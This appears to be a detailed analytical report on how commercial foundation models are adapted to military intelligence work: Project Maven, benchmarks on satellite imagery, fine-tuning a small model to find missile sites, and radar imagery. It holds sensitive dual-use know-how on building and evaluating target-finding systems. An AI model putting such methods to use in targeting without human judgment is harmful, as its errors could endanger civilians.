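# How Quickly Commercial Foundation Models Can Be Adapted to Military Intelligence Work

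## Intelligence work, foundation models and the steps of adaptation

Military intelligence means finding out what an adversary is doing, or what an area is like, soon enough for a commander to use the answer. Most of this work consists of looking, listening and reading. Armed forces now give some of it to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks with little or no further training. Companies such as OpenAI and Google built these models for civilian customers. A company can release a new model to the public in a day, but getting it into routine use by intelligence staff takes longer. The technology causes only part of the delay, and the rest comes from contracts, security rules, old software and people who have to decide whether they trust the output.

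### What intelligence staff do

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* divides intelligence work into a cycle of four steps. In direction, staff decide what the commander needs to know and which sensors or sources to assign to it. Collection gathers the raw material. Processing, which includes analysis, turns that material into intelligence, and dissemination delivers it in a usable form to whoever needs it. The US version, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), has six categories because it separates analysis from processing and adds evaluation and feedback. Collecting and studying the material is usually called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

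Day-to-day intelligence work is often routine. An imagery analyst may spend a shift watching drone video, counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, as Allen (2017) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A linguist listens to an intercepted radio call, translates it and marks the place names. One linguist can follow only one conversation at a time, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) points out, so a hundred recorded calls form a queue. An analyst of written material might read forty patrol reports in the morning, notice that three mention the same closed bridge, and write half a page about it.

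Recognising an object is a separate task from understanding what it means. Software that draws a box around a tank has only recognised it. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence, an operator sees a tank moving south and knows that friendly forces are one kilometre south of it. The operator concludes that the tank is advancing on them and is already within weapons range.

Some of this work becomes targeting support: finding, identifying, ranking or describing possible targets before a person decides on an attack. Intelligence staff also assess the damage afterwards. Targeting support is hard to separate from ordinary surveillance. Allen noted that counting cars in a video is low-stakes, but the same video can help decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policy debate has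 focused on whether AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and has neglected these uses, where errors already endanger civilians.

### Project Maven and the cost of labels

By 2016 the US Department of Defense had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Frank Kendall, then its head of acquisition, visited Baghdad that year and found that nobody was analysing the video from the small tactical drones, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, responded in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He assigned the new team to automate part of the video analysis in the campaign against the Islamic State, and told it to fit algorithms into existing programmes in 90-day sprints.

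The team bought commercial computer-vision technology, but it could not recognize a pickup truck seen from a drone until people trained it with labelled images. To label an image, a person finds the object and marks it in a format that the training software can use. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reported that Maven began with 38 classes of object. For the first training sets, people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The team also had to build its own computing clusters. Allen put the price of the project at about $70 million.

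The first algorithms reached analysts in the Middle East in December 2017, about six months after the money arrived, which was very fast by Pentagon standards. The terrain there had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as animals that the video had not shown. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80 percent just over a week in, after six rounds of refinement. The Modern War Institute describes a weaker start, with accuracy around 50 percent, many false detections, and special operations teams that saw potential but were not yet impressed.

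Even when done quickly, the old method took eight months from memo to battlefield and produced a system that recognised a few dozen kinds of object. Adding another kind would have required another batch of labelled video.

### What a foundation model changes

Foundation models address that last cost. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI noted that older classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories, and that adding a category requires new labelled data. They trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One of CLIP's two parts turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text belong together, and less similar when they do not.

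To classify a new picture with CLIP, the user types the candidate categories and the model picks the one whose text best matches the image. To add a category, the user only has to type another line. On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday photographs, CLIP matched ResNet-50, a well-known older classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Text models had developed in the same way a little earlier. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for the whole family in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They explain that when people must annotate every example, the cost of annotation limits how much a model can learn. If the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence, that limit mostly goes away, and what the model learns carries over to other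 tasks. A foundation model is still expensive to build, but it is cheap to move to a new use because the developer has already paid for the broad training and the next user pays only for the adaptation.

Researchers disagree about how much adaptation a military user still needs. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that this is why commercial laboratories work with militaries to fine-tune their models on military data. CLIP's result does not refute them, since the internet has many everyday photographs but much less thermal video from drones. The answer depends on how closely a given military task resembles something in the broad training data, and only a test on that task can settle it. Bommasani and colleagues stress that all systems adapted from the same model also inherit its flaws.

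Users have three main ways to put such a model to work.

- Zero-shot use means giving the model a task by instruction alone, with no examples and no further training. An analyst asks it to find aircraft in 500 images after showing it 0 labelled ones.
- Retrieval means searching a document store and placing the passages found in the model's input, so that it can answer from them. The software searches 10,000 reports and hands the model the 6 passages that mention a certain bridge.
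- Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples from the intended field. Engineers take a model that has seen 400 million ordinary images and train it further on 2,000 labelled radar images.

### Counting the errors

From a figure such as "right 80 percent of the time", as in Maven's first week, an analyst cannot tell whether the software missed objects or reported objects that were not there. Three measures distinguish these errors. Suppose a unit searches 10,000 satellite images for missile launchers, and 100 of the images contain one launcher each.

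Suppose a system searches 10,000 images for launchers, and 100 of the images contain one launcher each. Recall is the share of the objects present that the system finds. If it finds 90 of the 100 launchers, recall is 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without the object that the system wrongly flags. If it flags 495 of the 9,900 empty images, the rate is 5 percent. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that are correct. Here 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, so precision is about 15 percent.

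Both of the first two numbers look respectable, and yet five alerts in six are wrong. The reason is that launchers are rare. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images that contain a launcher, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If half the images contained launchers instead of one in a hundred, the same system would reach a precision of about 95 percent. A vendor's test results can therefore overstate precision in the field, because test sets usually have a far higher share of images with launchers than real desert imagery does.

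### The steps from release to routine use

Between the public release of a model and its routine use by intelligence staff lie six steps.

1. *Adequate performance on the task.* Someone has to try the model on the real job, with images or reports like the ones the unit handles, and count the errors.
2. *Specialisation.* If zero-shot use falls short, engineers add retrieval or fine-tune the model. They may have to do it more than once: the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, expects some defence models to need retuning with government data as conditions change. If zero-shot use is good enough, this step drops out.
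3. *Contract.* The two sides have to agree on price and on who may do what with the data. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Wharton business school, calls data rights a core challenge and adds that vendors must work out how the price of a pilot scales to thousands of users.
4. *Security approval.* An official must grant an authorization to operate, the formal decision that a system may run on a given government network. The Pentagon also grades cloud services by impact level, according to how sensitive the data in them may be; level 6 covers data classified Secret. Its target for getting new models to its staff is 30 days from public release.
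5. *Connection to data and software.* A model in a separate browser window cannot see the drone feed. Maven's engineers first thought that they only had to find the best algorithms, then discovered that these worked badly inside the older military systems and that users needed a new interface. The name survives in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for joining sensor feeds, detections and planning tools on one map.
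6. *Acceptance by users.* Analysts can ignore a tool that they have been ordered to try. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, maintains that AI "cannot think" and offers as support that a language model, if asked, will deny being able to generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. As a sign of the doubts that a new tool meets inside an intelligence agency, though, the article is worth taking seriously.

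The steps can overlap. The Maven team labelled data, built computing capacity, developed algorithms and collected user feedback at the same time, and Allen attributes much of the team's speed to this. In a traditional Pentagon purchase, separate organisations do these things one after another, over years.

When steps overlap, the total time is the length of the slowest chain. In an invented example, testing and fine-tuning a model take 6 weeks. Meanwhile the contract takes 8 weeks, and security approval, which in this case has to wait for the contract, takes another 20. Training the users takes 3 weeks at the end, for a total of 31 weeks. Halving the time for testing and fine-tuning would not change the total, but halving the time for security approval would cut it to 21 weeks. A step in one chain can also depend on a step in another. Engineers who want to fine-tune on classified imagery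 need a computer approved to hold it, so for them approval comes before specialisation.

One case suggests how long the non-technical steps can take. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. Pentagon staff got it on 31 August, nearly seven months later, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The planned uses included summarising policy documents and drafting contract papers, which the public ChatGPT could already do, so the delay was probably not a wait for the model to become good enough.

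### Available to staff, relied on for decisions

GenAI.mil also shows that an AI tool can be widely available at the Pentagon without being used much. The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when the portal opened, and 1.5 million people were using the portal by June, according to figures from the Pentagon's technology chief that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the end of August it had 1.7 million users, in a workforce of about 3 million. But in May, when the portal had 1.3 million users, they had entered a little over 57 million prompts in total, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in the five months or so since launch. Some people surely use it all day, but a great many must have tried it only a few times.

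The portal is also for unclassified work, much of it in personnel, logistics and contracting. None of those user counts is evidence that intelligence analysts depend on a model.

Reliance means that the output changes what someone reports or decides without a person first redoing the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, has partly reached this point. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that the agency now labels its AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that people take no part in sending them out, Breaking Defense reported. Whitworth was talking about AI products in general, so his remarks do not show that a commercial foundation model made them.

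The same agency had started a pilot programme in 2024 to check the reliability of large visual models and certify them (Defense One, 2024). Giving an analyst an account on a portal does not require anyone to check how often the model is wrong about the particular thing that analyst is looking for.

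## How general models read satellite and drone imagery without extra training

An intelligence unit can try a new model on overhead images the day it gets access, before anyone has labelled anything. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,738 satellite images of military sites in 24 countries, about 35 times as many as the closest earlier set, which held 300 pictures of missile sites. They tested 43 vision-language models on questions about the images. These are foundation models that take images and text together and answer in text or marked locations. The best model picked the right type of site in 88 percent of questions. When the models had to mark where a particular object was, the best score was 50 percent, and most models scored close to zero.

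### Where the detail goes

Most photographs on the internet show their subject from about head height, upright and large in the frame. Satellite images show it from above, so a lorry becomes a pale rectangle without wheels or windscreen, and it may point in any direction. None of the tests below isolates the effect of this arbitrary rotation, so its share of the errors is unknown.

The effect of size is easier to calculate. In the drone videos of *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026), the average object covers 0.24 percent of the image, which in a high-definition frame is a square of about 70 pixels a side. Satellite scenes are harsher. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoScope*, take a scene 10,000 pixels on a side, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. That is 100 million pixels, and a vision-language model accepts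 a few million. Software therefore shrinks the scene at least fivefold per side before the model receives it. If *L* is the length of an object in metres, *g* the ground covered by one pixel and *s* the shrinking factor, then

$$\text{length in pixels} = \frac{L}{g\,s}$$

A car 4.5 metres long starts with 15 pixels and ends with 3.

The model then cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In an example from *SQuID* (Massih, Cosatto and Min, 2026), an image 1,024 pixels on a side becomes a grid of 64 by 64 tokens. Many models then merge neighbouring tokens. In the shrunken satellite scene, one patch covers 24 by 24 metres, so a single token has to represent a small car park.

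Shrinking an image permanently destroys detail. Massih and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether the tokens lose more of it or models have not learned to use what the tokens contain. The answer matters for fine-tuning, because training can teach a model to use information but cannot restore lost pixels.

### Describing a scene

Lai and colleagues tested scene reading mainly with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct broad type, such as port, barracks or launch site, 82 percent of the time, and the correct finer subtype 88 percent. Other well-known models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58 and 70 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 61 and 41, and the average over all 43 models was 50 and 54. The conclusion that current models are competent at coarse scene reading holds for the best of them.

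The questions were also easier than an analyst's. For each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank the possible wrong answers by how well they matched the image, then dropped the best and worst matches. A real analyst has no list of options to choose from and must also rule out the closest look-alikes.

Free descriptions are harder to mark because many different descriptions of one image can be right. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore usually compare the wording with a reference text. On *RRS-10K*, a fluent description that scores well by this method is poor evidence that the model has identified the site. DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, got 6 percent of the site-subtype questions right but scored 89 out of 100 for its descriptions, about the same as the best models.

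Models did worst when asked what a site was used for, such as logistics, reconnaissance or training. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67 percent on this task, but the average was 29 percent.

### Finding an object's location

To mark a location, a model gives the coordinates of a box. Researchers compare it with the correct box by dividing the area that the two share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

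A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box reaches 0.5. Small objects leave little room for error. An otherwise perfect box that is one pixel off to the side scores 0.99 if it is 300 pixels wide, but only 0.5 if it is 3 pixels wide.

On *RRS-10K*, GPT-5.4 marked 50 percent of objects correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 26 percent and GPT-4o marked 15 percent. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to write the descriptions of the objects before another model drew the boxes and people corrected them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored exactly 0, as did most of Alibaba's Qwen models, probably because they wrote their coordinates in a format that the scoring program did not expect. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) reports results on DIOR-RSVG, a public set of civilian overhead images. A much smaller Qwen model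 marked 36 percent of objects correctly, another small general model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, marked 60 percent, and a specialised model with only 2 billion parameters marked 94 percent.

Models have quickly become better at locating objects in images. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the subject of an early test titled *Good at captioning, bad at counting*, was also bad at locating objects. Massih and colleagues cite a score of about 8 percent on DIOR-RSVG. Newer models are close to people on ordinary pictures. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 93 for locating objects, and humans scored 96. *RRS-10K* predates these models, so its 50 percent is probably too low for the models of late 2026. Their precision is still uneven. *MarrBench* (2026) covers classic vision tasks such as outlining glands in a tissue image, and the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 65 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 and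 GPT-6.1 Sol traced all 11 glands in one image, but both missed a thin faulty line on a circuit board.

### Counting

The best model on *RRS-10K* answered 64 percent of the counting questions correctly. Disaster relief provides a better test of current models. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pairs of images from before and after 15 disasters, each covering about 820 by 820 metres. The instructions defined terms such as "damaged", and the models had to answer with a number. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four models already trained on overhead images and built a system called SIREN, which detects each building and road, classifies it and then counts with ordinary code. The table gives the average error per image pair.

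| | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments | Destroyed buildings among vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 1,927 | 1,927 | 1,748 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.74 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.97 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Always answering zero | 9.31 | 3.27 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Best fine-tuned overhead model | 3.15 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| SIREN | 2.90 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

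Image pairs had about nine damaged buildings on average, which is also the average error from always answering zero. Claude's count was off by about half that. This is accurate enough to sort streets by how badly they were damaged, but too crude to estimate casualties. On blocked roads, Claude beat all four fine-tuned models.

When the objects were rare, GPT-6.1 Sol's counts were less accurate than answering zero every time. For destroyed buildings among vegetation, answering zero would have given an error of only 0.28. GPT's error was 1.17, so most of it must have come from false alarms, buildings it counted that did not qualify. Changing the instructions helped little. Claude's error rose by 18 percent when it had to list the buildings before counting them, and more reasoning effort improved GPT's counts of damaged buildings but worsened its counts of destroyed ones.

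In the same study, SatlasPretrain, the strongest fine-tuned model on damaged buildings, needed 400 labelled scenes to bring its error down to 4.71, about the same as Claude's error with none. With all 4,627 training scenes, SatlasPretrain's error fell to 3.15. Zero-shot use would therefore save a unit from labelling roughly 400 scenes if Claude's error is acceptable, but a unit that needs a lower error would have to label many more.

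Zero-shot use is slower once the work begins. Answering eight questions over 100 square kilometres would take about 1.5 hours with Claude and 4 hours with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 1.6 minutes with SIREN. These figures assume that requests run one after another, so running them in parallel would take less time. Human analysts at mapping services take hours or days.

Deng and colleagues looked for the point at which counting breaks down. They cut pieces out of aerial images, each with a known number of cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks, and asked eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) for the total. Most models were fairly accurate up to about five objects and then fell further and further short. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer *c* to a view with *n* objects followed roughly

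$$c(n) = 1.36\,n^{0.76}$$

so that 100 cars produce an answer of about 45. The limit depends on the size of the objects as well. On drone images, where objects have more pixels, the same model stayed within 15 percent up to 40 objects. When the researchers shrank those images threefold, it undercounted at every number.

### Searching an archive by text

Archive search usually relies on CLIP-type models. The software processes every image tile in advance, so a new search takes only one quick comparison per tile. The tiles that best match the analyst's words appear first.

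At Google, Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested general models with 33 queries on about a million image tiles from the United States, in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval*. They scored each model with a modified average precision, which is higher when matching tiles rank near the top. The best general model, C-RADIOv4, scored 62.1. Google's own model, made by training the general model SigLIP2 on more than 200 million overhead examples, scored 68.7, compared with 50.7 for SigLIP2 itself. Switching from SigLIP2 to C-RADIOv4 would have brought almost two thirds of that gain without extra training.

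General models still trail the specialised model on queries about how objects relate. In the researchers' examples, general models given the query "car parked on grass" returned tiles with cars and grass in separate places. The specialised model was only slightly better on FAIR1M, a dataset that divides aircraft, ships and vehicles into 37 fine-grained types, where it scored 48.1 against 46.0 for the best general model.

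The million-tile test measures precision better than recall. Annotators checked only each model's top 30 tiles for each query, so a match that every model ranked lower counted as a non-match. The score is enough for an analyst who wants a few examples of a construction site beside a river, but someone who must find every launcher in a province cannot tell from it how many remain further down the list.

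### Zooming, tiling and separate detectors

Software can avoid much of the shrinking by cutting a scene into pieces and passing each to the model at a higher resolution. Splitting also leaves fewer objects to count in each piece. By the formula above, the model would count 45 cars in a single view of 100, but about 16 in each of four views of 25, or 63 in total.

But every empty piece can produce a false alarm. The models tested by Deng and colleagues reported an average of 0.8 to 2.4 objects in pieces that contained none of the requested kind. When a view held only one or two objects, splitting it into a fixed grid of 16 pieces gave a count 2.6 times too high. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off with SIREN's building detector, where tiling every image improved the counts in dense towns but worsened them in sparse areas. In a search for rare military equipment, almost all the pieces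 are empty, so tiling every image is a bad default.

The *GeoScope* program splits a view only when the model counts more than five objects in it, or counts none in a view that the software has shrunk. Deng and colleagues tested it on *UHR-Micro* (2026), a benchmark for tiny objects in images of about 4,800 by 3,200 pixels, where an exact count scores 100. *GeoScope* raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 24 to 40 for counts over the whole image and from 13 to 49 for counts within a given region. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, scored 37 and 10 without such help. *GeoScope* helped little with identification, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 3 to 8 on questions about particular aircraft types, such as the Airbus A220.

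The value of adding a separate detector depends on what it has learned to detect. Deng and colleagues tested three general detectors that search for whatever the user types. These detectors had median counting errors between 72 and 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B in a single view and 33 percent with splitting. Chua, Zolotas and Arana-Catania (2025), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing*, trained a small detector on satellite images of aircraft and drew its boxes on each picture before passing it to GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. The average error fell only from 8.45 to 8.27 aircraft on clear images, but it halved on images with artificial noise.

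*SQuID* contains the most careful test of this division of labour. Its 2,000 questions are about quantities, such as the number of buildings within 200 metres of water. GPT-5 alone, with minimal reasoning effort, answered 28 percent correctly. Massih and colleagues then had GPT-5 write a short program for each question, while a separate model outlined the buildings and water for the program to measure. This raised the score to 42 percent when the outlining models had been trained on the same kinds of object, but with SAM-3, a general outlining model, the score was 23 percent, lower than GPT-5 alone. When the researchers supplied correct outlines, the same programs answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, which suggests that the programs were mostly sound and most of the errors came from reading the image.

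Newer models still have that weakness. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test of agents working with satellite archives, the six leading models answered 92 percent of questions whose answers they could compute from recorded data, but 61 percent of those that required them to map something from the imagery.

A military user can apply zooming and selective splitting immediately, because both run as ordinary software around an unchanged model. Training a detector to recognise a particular launcher, by contrast, requires labelled pictures of that launcher.

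### From civilian scenes to military ones

Civilian results carry over best where image resolution is the limit. An army truck and a delivery truck are both only a few pixels long in a shrunken satellite scene, and a model will probably undercount a row of 40 of either. Archive searches for common things such as boats, airfields or construction sites should transfer for the same reason. *RRS-10K* tested models on broad types of military site, so no extrapolation from civilian results is needed there.

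The disaster counts apply only partly to war damage. An earthquake and an air strike can both flatten a house, but a "destroyed" building looks different even from one disaster to another, since wildfires leave burned ruins and hurricanes leave debris. A bomb that goes through a roof and wrecks the rooms below may leave the building looking nearly whole from above. The 15 events were all natural disasters and wildfires, so the error rates for war damage are unknown.

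General models do badly at naming exact types of airliner, even though people photograph airliners constantly. They would probably do worse on a rare air-defence radar, which appears in far fewer public images. The tests also used ordinary optical images, not the radar and thermal images that armed forces depend on at night and under cloud.

These tests also cannot measure precision in the field. Every image in *RRS-10K* shows a military site, so its scores do not measure how often a model would falsely report a launch site in ordinary farmland. The cars in the disaster areas were not hidden under netting or mixed with inflatable decoys, so that imagery does not test how well a model handles deliberate deception.

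## Fine-tuning image models for military objects and sensors

A general model that can tell a port from a barracks may still miss the kind of launcher a unit is searching for, and it may be nearly useless on radar images. Fine-tuning is the usual remedy. The training run can be short, but most of the time goes into getting the examples and then testing how often the tuned model is wrong.

### What fine-tuning changes

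Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, which the model multiplies with the image data, layer after layer. During fine-tuning, a program measures how far each answer was from the right one and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers decide how many of the numbers may move. They can freeze the whole model and train only a small classifier on top of it, or they can let everything change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that freezes each original matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

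$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has only a few columns, and *A* has only a few rows. If *W* is a 768-by-768 matrix, and *B* has three columns and *A* three rows, training adjusts 4,608 numbers instead of 589,824.

This compromise loses little accuracy. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested ways of adapting DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on photographs, to ten radar recognition tasks. With the model frozen, the best added classifier averaged 47.5 percent accuracy. LoRA reached 71.7 percent and full fine-tuning 70.5 percent, although LoRA trained only 1.35 million parameters, compared with 87 million for full fine-tuning. A unit with a few graphics chips can therefore fine-tune a model of this size about as well as one with a computing centre.

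### MilChat: a missile-site finder from 300 images

The most directly military example is MilChat, which its makers later renamed SAMChat. Köksal and Alatan (2025), at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, wanted a small model that would identify surface-to-air missile sites when asked simply to explain a satellite image. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters.

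The coordinates came from a public file that satellite-imagery hobbyists had compiled. Köksal and Alatan downloaded an image for each location, and an expert in military aerial imagery checked whether a military area was visible. This left 318 images of 129 sites. For civilian examples, they took random images from around city centres.

They then had Qwen2-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family, describe every image. They classed a military image as easy if its description contained a word such as "military", "missile" or "silo", and as hard if it didn't. The training set had 101 easy military images and 200 civilian ones. The test set had 15 easy military images, 188 hard ones and 100 civilian ones.

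Köksal and Alatan trained the small model in several ways. In the simplest, it learned to reproduce the large model's descriptions. In another, it learned from longer descriptions that GPT-4o had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning from visible features, such as launch pads, to a conclusion. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers for each image and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored well if it used a military word for a military image or avoided such words for a civilian one, with a bonus for the right format. They trained the final model with both the reasoning texts and reinforcement learning.

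| Training | Easy sites found (of 15) | Hard sites found (of 188) | Recall | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 34 | 19.2% | 1 |
| Descriptions | 11 | 86 | 47.8% | 1 |
| Reasoning texts | 13 | 135 | 72.9% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14 | 144 | 77.8% | 4 |
| Reasoning texts, then reinforcement learning | 15 | 149 | 80.8% | 2 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, both long out of date, found about a third of the sites without extra training. The 72-billion-parameter model found 7.4 percent. A model one thirty-sixth its size, fine-tuned on 300 images, found eleven times as many sites as it did.

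### Was the large model really so bad?

That last comparison is worthless because Köksal and Alatan built the test set from 15 images that the large model had caught and 188 that it had missed, which fixed its score at 15 out of 203, or 7.4 percent. In its free descriptions of all 318 military images, the model used a military word for 101, or 32 percent.

The same model, with no training, did far better when the question changed. It recognised 245 of the 318, or 77 percent, when asked directly whether the image showed a military area, and 219 when given multiple-choice questions. Köksal and Alatan regard the direct question as too strong a hint, because it turns describing an image into checking a suggestion. That is fair if the goal is a model that identifies military areas without being prompted, but an analyst looking for missile sites would ask about them directly.

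The false alarm rate for the direct question was not reported. A model that answered yes to every image would have scored 318 out of 318, so the 77 percent could reflect good recognition or a tendency to answer yes. MilChat's 80.8 percent comes from a harder set of images, and its recall would probably be higher on an ordinary mix. The two scores therefore don't show which model would serve an analyst better.

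This objection does not apply to the small model's improvement from 19.2 to 80.8 percent, because its mistakes played no part in choosing the test images. It is less clear what the model learned. A description of circular pads inside a fence counted as a miss if it lacked one of the military words. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone still reached 77.8 percent. It was trained without model descriptions or expert explanations, using only scores for including those words on the right images. The most likely explanation is that the untrained model could already distinguish many of these sites from towns, and that much of the training taught it to use those words.

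The civilian images also make the task easier. Missile sites tend to be in remote places, while the civilian images came from in and around cities, so a model could do well on this test by learning to recognise remoteness. Köksal and Alatan mention that MilChat can mistake industrial plants and circular fields for missile sites, and a search of open country would turn up many more of those than 100 images of cities and their outskirts would.

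### One site in 10,000 images

Köksal and Alatan report a precision of 98 percent, but they calculated it from the civilian images alone. It is the share of those images that the model left unflagged, so it corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Missile sites are much rarer than the launchers in the earlier example. If one image tile in 10,000 contains a site, the formula used there gives

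$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.808 \times 0.0001}{0.808 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.004$$

About 0.4 percent of the alerts would be right, or one in 250.

Such a model could still be useful as a filter. In a million tiles with 100 sites, it would flag about 81 of the sites, miss the other 19, and also flag about 20,000 empty tiles. If an analyst needs ten seconds per tile, checking the flagged tiles would take about 56 hours, while checking all million would take nearly 2,800. The model would not work as an alarm that someone acts on directly, because nearly all of its alerts would be false.

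Two false alarms in 100 images also gives only a very rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 7 percent. At the low end, one alert in 31 would be right, and at the high end, about one in 870. The interval accounts only for chance in which civilian images were chosen, and it assumes that the search area looks like the outskirts of cities.

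The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,400 for half of the alerts to be right. A tester would have to run a model on about 37,000 empty images without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets that rate. Köksal and Alatan had collected thousands of civilian images but tested on 100. Empty images are easy to get, so they could have tested for false alarms much more thoroughly with little extra work.

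### Broader skills need more examples

*TinyRS-R1* (2025) adapted the same 2-billion-parameter model as MilChat, but for satellite images in general rather than for answering one question. Its training began with a million satellite images.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Jilin University in China went further in *GeoSolver*. They fine-tuned GLM-4.1V, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 380,000 examples that contained written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They also trained a second model to estimate at each point whether the reasoning is still sound. This checker needed about 2 million examples, which software produced without hand labelling. It either had the first model try a problem many times and recorded which lines of reasoning led to the right answer, or took correct reasoning and deliberately shifted a box or changed a count.

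The share of correct object counts rose from 17 percent to 50 percent after the first fine-tuning and to 64 percent after reinforcement learning. The detection score rose from 4 to 59 and then to 74. Part of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions, which the developers had not yet trained the starting model to do. Their finished version of GLM-4.1V is therefore a better comparison. On one dataset of overhead images, it counted correctly 59 percent of the time, and GeoSolver did so 84 percent of the time. On another counting dataset, however, GeoSolver scored 45.5 percent, below the 63.5 percent scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that is now several generations old.

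The checker can speed up adaptation because it also works on models it was not trained with. Sun and colleagues had general models produce 32 answers to each question and used the checker to pick the best. With the checker, models that had not been fine-tuned on satellite images outperformed several earlier models that had. A unit could therefore start using a newly released model with an existing checker before fine-tuning it, if it has enough computing power to run the model 32 times per question.

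### Radar

The work described so far used ordinary optical images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and computes an image from the echoes. In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright spots where metal corners reflect the pulses back, with grainy noise around it and a dark shadow behind it. The spots move and change brightness when the viewing angle changes. Very few such images are on the internet, so a model trained on internet photographs has had almost none to learn from.

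Inkawhich measured how badly such models transfer. He left each model unchanged, used it to find the training image most similar to each test image, and gave the test image the same label. On average over ten tasks, DINOv2 was right 29.5 percent of the time. DINOv3, a newer model with 78 times as many parameters, reached only 34.4 percent. A much older and smaller network, with 11 million parameters, scored 60.3 percent after training on radar images. A DINOv3 version trained on satellite photographs scored 25.6 percent, while the version of the same size trained on web images scored 30.8 percent, so the overhead view is apparently a minor part of the problem.

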